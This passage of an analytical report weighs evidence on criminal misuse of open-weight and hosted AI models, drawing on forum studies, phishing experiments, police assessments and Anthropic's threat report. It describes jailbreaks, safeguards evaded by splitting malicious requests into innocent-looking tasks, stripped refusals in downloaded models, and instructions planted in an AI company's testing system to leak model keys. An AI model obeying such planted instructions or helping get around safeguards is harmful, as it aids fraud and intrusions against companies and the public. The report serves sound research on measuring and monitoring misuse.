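Other research partly supports the scepticism. In a 2026 study cited by Hughes and colleagues, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette examined 160 forum discussions and also found many attempts to jailbreak mainstream tools but very little successful use of services made for criminals.

Lin and colleagues found more practical interest in their later study of uncensored models. On three underground forums, they identified 32 listings related to such models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users were giving newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT from open-weight models. This is evidence that people are teaching each other to use open-weight models for crime, but 32 listings are few, and a tutorial doesn't show how many readers followed it.

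The main objection to forum research is that successful criminals may not post. Someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret, and organised groups often talk in private channels that researchers can't read. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that when a technique works, somebody usually starts selling tools or guides for it. They found no such market for AI tools in the technical side of hacking. Their argument is reasonable for small-time criminals, who buy most of what they use, but weaker for a closed group with its own programmers.

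Hughes and colleagues also conclude that the safeguards on hosted models hinder beginners. Cisco Talos concluded the opposite from attackers' logs it collected in 2026, which showed that most of those attackers persuaded the models to help without any sophisticated technique. The two kinds of evidence may cover different people, because a forum attracts users who need help, whereas logs also include people who succeeded at once. Both sources agree that skill matters. Talos found that beginners could make malicious tools with AI but had limited success, while advanced users achieved far more.

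### Talk about fraud and the work of fraud

The forum posts contain more signs of AI use in fraud and small money-making schemes than in hacking. Hughes and colleagues found people using models to fill websites with text that attracts advertising money, run fake social media accounts and message romance scam targets. These schemes earn very little per message or page, so they were heavily automated long before ChatGPT.

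One forum user claimed to sell sexual content under a false identity, using a cloned voice for messages and, in rare cases, a faked face on live video calls. Another reported seeing people give a "local AI" a false profile, photos and videos and let it answer messages by itself. "Local" suggests that the model ran on these people's own computers, which would make this a rare report of self-hosting for deception. The same user said such chatbots were easy to spot by asking a complicated question.

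AI has also made some of these schemes harder. Forum users complained that lonely people now talk to chatbots instead, and that others distrust any stranger who writes to them. Some advised going back to real conversations, with fewer customers and higher prices.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied where in the fraud business people discuss AI most. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor, and sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. People often discussed generative AI in the communities for sharing knowledge, but almost never in those focused on carrying out a fraud.

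This could mean that fraudsters talk about AI more than they use it, but the communities for the later stages are also small. The one about attacking banks had 1,476 posts in the study, compared with 31,133 in the general fraud community. These smaller communities also specialise in topics like forged documents and money laundering, where a text generator may not help much. A fraudster who writes emails with a model would probably discuss it in the general community. The study covers generative AI as a whole, so it can't show whether people meant ChatGPT or a downloaded model.

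### Do people fall for phishing written by these services?

Lin and colleagues tested whether people recognise phishing from the services in the Malla study. They showed 83 American adults a mix of emails written by the services and public chatbots, real phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and harmless business emails. The participants said whether they thought each email was phishing, then did the same for a similar mix of websites.

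| What participants saw | Emails judged to be phishing | Websites judged to be phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the AI services and chatbots | 78% | 73% |
| Real phishing from before GPT-3.5 | 69% | 58% |
| Harmless | 37% | 45% |

Participants spotted the AI-written phishing material more often than the ordinary kind, by 9 percentage points for emails and 15 for websites. If every answer were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the email gap would run from about 1 to 16 points. But each participant judged several emails, so the real uncertainty is probably greater, and the gap could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the website gap.

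The difference probably comes from the requests. The team used example requests from the sellers' advertisements, and only five of those requests asked for phishing emails. About 77 percent of the resulting emails urgently demanded personal information or a similar action, compared with 30 percent of the older phishing emails, which more often tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open a document. A competent fraudster could ask a model for emails like the older ones.

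The test is also a poor guide to how many people would be deceived in real life. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, and they called more than a third of the harmless emails phishing. They did not see sender addresses or web links, which often reveal a fraud. Nearly all the models behind the services and chatbots were hosted, so the results don't describe open-weight models.

A click rate would be a better measure. Researchers measure it by sending phishing messages to people who don't know which messages are part of a test, and counting how many follow the link. Suppose a company sends its usual test email to a random half of its staff and a version written by an open-weight model to the other half. If 10 percent click on the first and 12 percent on the second, the model's email is slightly more effective, but the company would need about 3,800 people in each half to have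 an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The model must also have the same information about each person as the human writer had. Otherwise the test may measure the effect of better research about the target instead of better writing.

Evidence for a claim about open-weight models also depends on which model was tested. A high click rate for emails written by a hosted model shows what AI can write. A good open-weight model might do as well, but that needs testing.

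The Malla team also looked for the services' output in real attacks. It used the services to generate emails and web pages, compared these with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and found no close matches. But a model usually writes something different each time, so this method would find only near-copies and can't rule out that criminals had used the services.

### What is known about scam centres

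A scam centre is an organised operation whose staff contact victims by phone or message, often from another country. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the cybercrime assessment of the European Union's police agency, reports that criminals in this kind of fraud use AI models to help write software and to produce scripts for call-centre workers. They also use voice chatbots to make first contact with large numbers of people, so that human staff spend time only on the promising ones.

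If a scam call centre uses a chatbot to call 10,000 people and passes on only the 100 who seem interested, its workers make 9,900 fewer calls. Europol doesn't say how many centres work this way or which models they use.

It does report, citing information from industry, that criminals frequently rely on "public, jailbroken" models. "Public" might mean chatbots that anyone can use or models that anyone can download. The first seems more likely, because someone who has downloaded a model can permanently remove its refusals instead of jailbreaking it. If so, many of these fraudsters depend on chatbots run by companies that could detect them.

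A fraudster with a perfect email still needs accounts to send it from and a way to collect the money, and an open-weight model supplies neither. In October 2025, police arrested members of a network in Latvia that rented out phone numbers to fraudsters. The network had about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, and its customers had used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts.

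Interviews could show how scam centres use AI. A former worker might describe which messages a model wrote and how often staff had to correct them, but might know only the name shown on the screen, not the underlying model. Hughes and colleagues note that existing interview studies mostly question police and other experts, who know about the attacks that defenders have noticed. They recommend interviewing members of the criminal communities. AI companies can also study scams in their own records, but only for models they host.

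### Police assessments and complaint figures

Police agencies see evidence that researchers can't, such as seized computers and victims' statements, but their public reports often leave out the details readers need to check their claims. Europol warned in March 2025 that AI was "turbocharging" organised crime, as Corder (2025) reported for the Associated Press. MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*, a news item on a Maryland state website, attributes this to AI helping gangs write in many languages, impersonate people convincingly and expand their operations more cheaply. These claims are plausible, but gangs could do all of this with a hosted model.

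Europol's 2026 assessment describes the dark web as an important hub for malicious models, which criminals build themselves or adapt from commercial products by removing the restrictions. It adds that criminals can improve a model's answers by giving it samples of malicious software or guides to fraud. This would be easiest with an open-weight model, but Europol does not name any models or say how many people use them. It also predicts that AI agents that carry out parts of a fraud by themselves will raise the threat to "unprecedented levels".

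According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The true losses could be higher, because many victims never report a fraud, or lower, because some may wrongly believe that AI was involved. Victims can't tell which model a fraudster used, so the losses can't be divided between hosted and open-weight models.

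## Comparing misuse of open-weight and hosted models when only one is monitored

Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports Lambert's observation, made on 6 October 2026, that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to hosted models. A company that hosts a model can record every request, while a model on a criminal's own computer sends no record to anyone. Hosted models would therefore make up most of the known cases even if criminals used both kinds equally often, so the pattern doesn't show that criminals prefer hosted models.

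### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons design. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and writes that they are not typical. The cases show what some people managed to do with Claude, but not how common each kind of misuse is.

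Several cases involved crime for profit. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

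The clearest fraud case is a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three in four profiles were characters played by Claude. Users paid to keep chatting, and the studio hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem authentic. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Europol's assessment has no comparable figures for scam centres.

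Anthropic could count the messages because they passed through its servers. If the studio had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had to find the studio's computers to learn as much. The studio probably would not have needed to remove that model's refusals, because its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

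Other companies' records help too. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that used fake grassroots posts. In July, Microsoft published a report on how a Russian espionage group, also covered in Anthropic's report, infected hotel guests' devices, so outsiders can compare the two accounts. When a criminal runs a private copy of GLM-5.3, there is no separate operator to receive a tip like OpenAI's.

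In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe (2026) summarises what Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by 1 July. In his reading, AI had mostly improved existing methods, especially researching targets and deceiving people. This partly matches Anthropic's September report, in which no hacking case depended on an entirely new technique. But Anthropic argues that AI has changed the economics, because one person can now do work that used to take a team.

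### Stolen keys and misleading model names

Many of the criminals in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys, so their requests appeared under the names of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' own.

A Russian-speaking criminal who had extorted hotel booking platforms began targeting AI companies. The criminal planted instructions in one company's automated testing system that caused it to reveal keys for several providers' models. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model.

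Stolen keys make self-hosting less necessary for avoiding payment records and hiding one's identity. But the requests pass through the hosting company, which can block them or cancel the key. A criminal who expects to lose access every few weeks may still want a private model as a backup.

A service may also use a different model from the one it names. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from Kimi or DeepSeek. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days.

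If that is right, someone who commits fraud with "Kimi" through Moonshot's service may be using Claude. The logs of the hacker in Zhuhai show that the agent called DeepSeek's API, but they can't fully establish which model answered. The claim needs confirmation because its only source is Anthropic, which competes with both companies. Investigators can be surer of the model when they find its files on a criminal's computer.

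### Who else in the report used a local model

Anthropic's report mentions a few people who ran models on their own equipment, but none of them was committing crimes for gain. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs entirely on the client's premises with local models, so closing the consultant's account stopped the design work but not the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. A Russian team wanted to put a small language model on attack drones.

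The report does not call these models open-weight, but they probably were, since few organisations can train their own. It also doesn't say why these people chose local models. Secrecy is a likely reason in the first two cases, and a drone has to keep working when it loses its connection. A fraudster has less need for secrecy or offline use, although avoiding account bans would be useful to anyone.

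No open-weight model is named in any of the criminal cases. The criminal who attacked AI companies used a "local model gateway", but this doesn't show that the models were open-weight, because a gateway is a program that passes requests to models that may be hosted. The dating studio used a small model from another provider to suggest replies to its human workers, but Anthropic does not say which.

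This absence is weak evidence that criminals avoid open-weight models. Anthropic can learn that someone uses a local model only if that person also uses Claude and reveals that there. A fraudster who does everything with a downloaded copy of Qwen can't appear in the report.

### How unequal detection distorts the count

Suppose criminals run 100 operations with hosted models and 100 with self-hosted ones, and investigators detect 50 of the hosted operations but only 2 of the self-hosted ones. Hosted models then account for 50 of the 52 known cases, or 96 percent, although criminals used them in only half of all operations.

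Somebody who knew the detection rates could correct for this by dividing the number of known cases by the rate. For the self-hosted operations, that would be 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100. In reality nobody knows the rate, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what one assumes:

| Assumed share of self-hosted operations that investigators detect | Estimated number of operations, from two known cases |
|---|---|
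| 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 5% | 40 |
| 2% | 100 |

The same two cases can therefore support a claim that self-hosted misuse is a tenth as common as hosted misuse, or that it is equally common. An analyst can get a high figure simply by assuming that investigators miss nearly every case.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the detection rate were exactly 2 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for two known cases would run from about 13 to 360 operations. One more detected case would raise the central estimate from 100 to 150.

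The detection rate also varies with the type of crime and the type of criminal. A honeypot may record an attack on an exposed server, while a romance scam written on a laptop leaves only ordinary-looking messages. Criminals who know how to run a model privately may also be better at hiding their other activities. If so, applying one rate to all criminals would underestimate misuse by the most skilled groups.

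The bias affects how many cases investigators can connect to a particular model, but victims notice missing money and locked files whichever model the criminal used. A very large increase would therefore appear in crime totals even if nobody could explain it.

### What criminals would do without open-weight models

The marginal effect of open-weight models depends on what criminals could get from hosted ones. The two are not complete substitutes, because a criminal can plan an attack with Claude and use a private model for the steps Claude refuses.

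AISI and Anthropic stress that developers permanently lose control of a model when they publish its weights. Fasano and colleagues conclude from their tests that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the hacking abilities available to malicious people. This can cause much additional harm only if the safeguards on hosted models stop many criminals, or at least slow them down.

Anthropic's own cases give mixed evidence on how well safeguards and monitoring limit misuse of a hosted model. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the operator split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Bans can also be short-lived. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a service that gave virologists in blocked countries access to Claude, but its operator was back within days. An open-weight model adds less harm if criminals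 can already do much of it with Claude. Still, monitoring let Anthropic eventually find these people, close their accounts and, in many cases, pass information to the authorities.

Whether a ban matters depends on how quickly a criminal can get a new account. Suppose a gang using a hosted model breaks into two companies a week, but loses its account every three weeks and needs a week to replace it. It manages six break-ins every four weeks. With a weaker downloaded model, it breaks into only 1.75 companies a week but never loses access, so it manages seven in four weeks. The downloaded model's marginal effect is one extra break-in every four weeks. If the gang could replace its account in a day, the hosted model would allow more than seven break-ins in the same period, and the downloaded model would add none.

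Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. In his view, defenders also have more room to improve, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, and they have a strong reason to adopt new tools because they are losing. He adds that AI good enough to deceive people has been available for years without transforming crime.

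Saxe weighs benefits against harms, so his argument could be right even if open-weight models help many criminals, and it isn't evidence that crime wouldn't increase. He accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers "more capability in the shadows", but he considers it a greater danger that the world's computer systems might come to depend on models under Chinese influence.

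Saxe wrote in July that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. That assumption looks doubtful, because the criminals in Anthropic's September report relied on one, some for weeks. They may be unusual, since Anthropic could find only people who had risked using a monitored model, but they show that monitoring does not deter everyone.

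Defenders also don't benefit equally. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the dual use gap* points out that small organisations, local governments and volunteers who maintain free software may lack the tools or expertise to benefit. A bank can have AI check its code every night, while a dentist's office may be running a program that nobody has updated for three years, and a criminal can try the same attack on thousands of such offices. Open-weight models lower the cost of the tools for both sides, but defenders still need someone to install the repairs.

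Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is the favourite example of people who expect open models to help defenders. Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *when guardrails go wrong*, published in The Batch, that it showed why open models make defence easier. The case shows only that one well-staffed technology company benefited.

Saxe has argued the opposite more forcefully than his July post suggests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expects private models without safeguards to bring more attacks in which a person supervises a team of AI agents with only occasional checks. The two pieces are compatible if defenders can move fast enough, but he doesn't prove in either that they can.

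### Lambert's prediction and the October flaws

Lambert tried to settle part of the dispute by looking at what happened after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In a post on 6 October, 39 days after the weights came out, he argued that the model had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

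The argument was aimed at strong predictions, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert had acknowledged that month, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier alarms such as the one over GPT-4, when the risk was more hypothetical.

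A wave of critical flaws in widely used software then emerged, and some people called it "Black October". One flaw, PHP2Shell, affected the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Others affected GitLab, where programmers store and share code. In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models.

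Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) replied that he still largely stood by his post but was nervous about it. He wrote that he was not a security expert and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period when the whole software industry has to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

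The October flaws provide little evidence about criminal use of open-weight models. Researchers can find and report a dangerous flaw before anyone uses it in an attack. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that the researchers who found the PHP flaws had used models from OpenAI and Google. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers through these flaws, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a page.

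### Why missing attacks prove little

A lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that there were few, because many could have happened without any being publicly linked to it. Suppose that by 6 October criminals had carried out either 5 or 50 serious attacks with the model, and that each had a 2 percent chance of being publicly linked to it by then. The chance of seeing no such report would be 90 percent with 5 attacks (0.98 to the 5th power) and 36 percent with 50. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is about a 71 percent chance that there were 5 attacks, a modest rise from 50 percent.

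If each attack had a 20 percent chance of being detected, the same lack of reports would be far more informative. The chance of no reports would be 33 percent with 5 attacks and about 1 in 70,000 with 50. People who disagree about what the lack of reports means therefore mostly disagree about how likely attacks are to be detected.

Timing also affects the comparison, because investigators need weeks or months to examine an attack and publish what they found. Anthropic's September report includes operations it had disrupted the previous December. Acronis published its study of the operator in Taiwan five days after Lambert's second post.

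The absence of reported attacks is also poor evidence of hidden crime. If every reported attack counts as proof of danger, and every missing one as proof that criminals are hiding well, no observation could contradict the theory. Lambert's argument works best against predictions of disaster, because hospitals and power companies would notice a disaster without knowing which model had caused it. It works poorly against a claim that open-weight models have made ordinary fraud 5 percent more common, because an increase that small could easily be hidden by normal changes from year to year.

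### What the main sources stand to gain

Anthropic sells access to hosted models and loses business when customers choose free ones. In its threat report, it also accuses Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese rivals of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The company therefore has a commercial reason to present open-weight models as dangerous and monitoring as valuable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an anonymous source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI labs, which are not named, or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

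Companies that favor open models have interests as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to produce more open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is running a platform for sharing models.

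Lambert has helped build open models at Ai2 and has campaigned against banning them. Saxe's advice would direct more money and better tools to his own profession. Although AISI sells nothing, it is a government body that tests for dangers, so it has some reason to emphasise them.

The claims may still be true despite these interests, and each source has also published things that did not suit it. Anthropic described how its safeguards failed, Lambert publicly questioned his own prediction, and Saxe warned about a kind of model whose spread he considers unavoidable. Readers can give these admissions somewhat more weight than claims that support a source's business or earlier position.

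### Data that would narrow the range

Police could learn the most from computers they have already seized. If they searched 200 computers from fraud cases and found an open-weight model with records of its use in the fraud on six, the share would be 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 6 percent. They would need to choose the computers at random, because searching only the most technically interesting ones would give too high a figure. The result would still apply only to criminals who get caught. Police would also have to distinguish a model that somebody used for fraud from one that came with another program or that nobody opened.

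Incident-response firms, which companies hire after a break-in, could record in every case whether there was any sign of AI, which model was used, and how the investigators knew. They would have to allow "unknown" as an answer, and it would probably be the most common one. Firms now tend to publish the unusual cases, so readers can't tell whether one attack with an open-weight model was found in ten investigations or a thousand.

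Wider honeypot networks would help estimate the detection rate instead of assuming it. Suppose two independent networks of decoy servers run for the same month. The first records 20 different operators and the second 15, with five appearing in both. The first network recorded a third of the operators that the second did, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 60. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is too low if some operators recognise and avoid every decoy, and it leaves out anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

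Researchers could also test investigators by staging 50 harmless attacks on practice networks, half with hosted models and half with self-hosted ones, and asking security firms to identify the model in each. If the firms identified the model in 12 of the 25 attacks with hosted models and one of the 25 with self-hosted models, that would give a rough idea of how much self-hosting hinders identification. The test would have to let the hosting companies search their records, as they do in real cases.

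Hosting companies could publish counts from random samples alongside their most striking cases. Anthropic did something similar for biology when it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating a similar search for fraud every few months would show whether detected fraud fell as open-weight models improved. A fall could mean that criminals were leaving hosted models or that they had become better at hiding their fraud, so the company would need to check how many planted test cases its staff could find.
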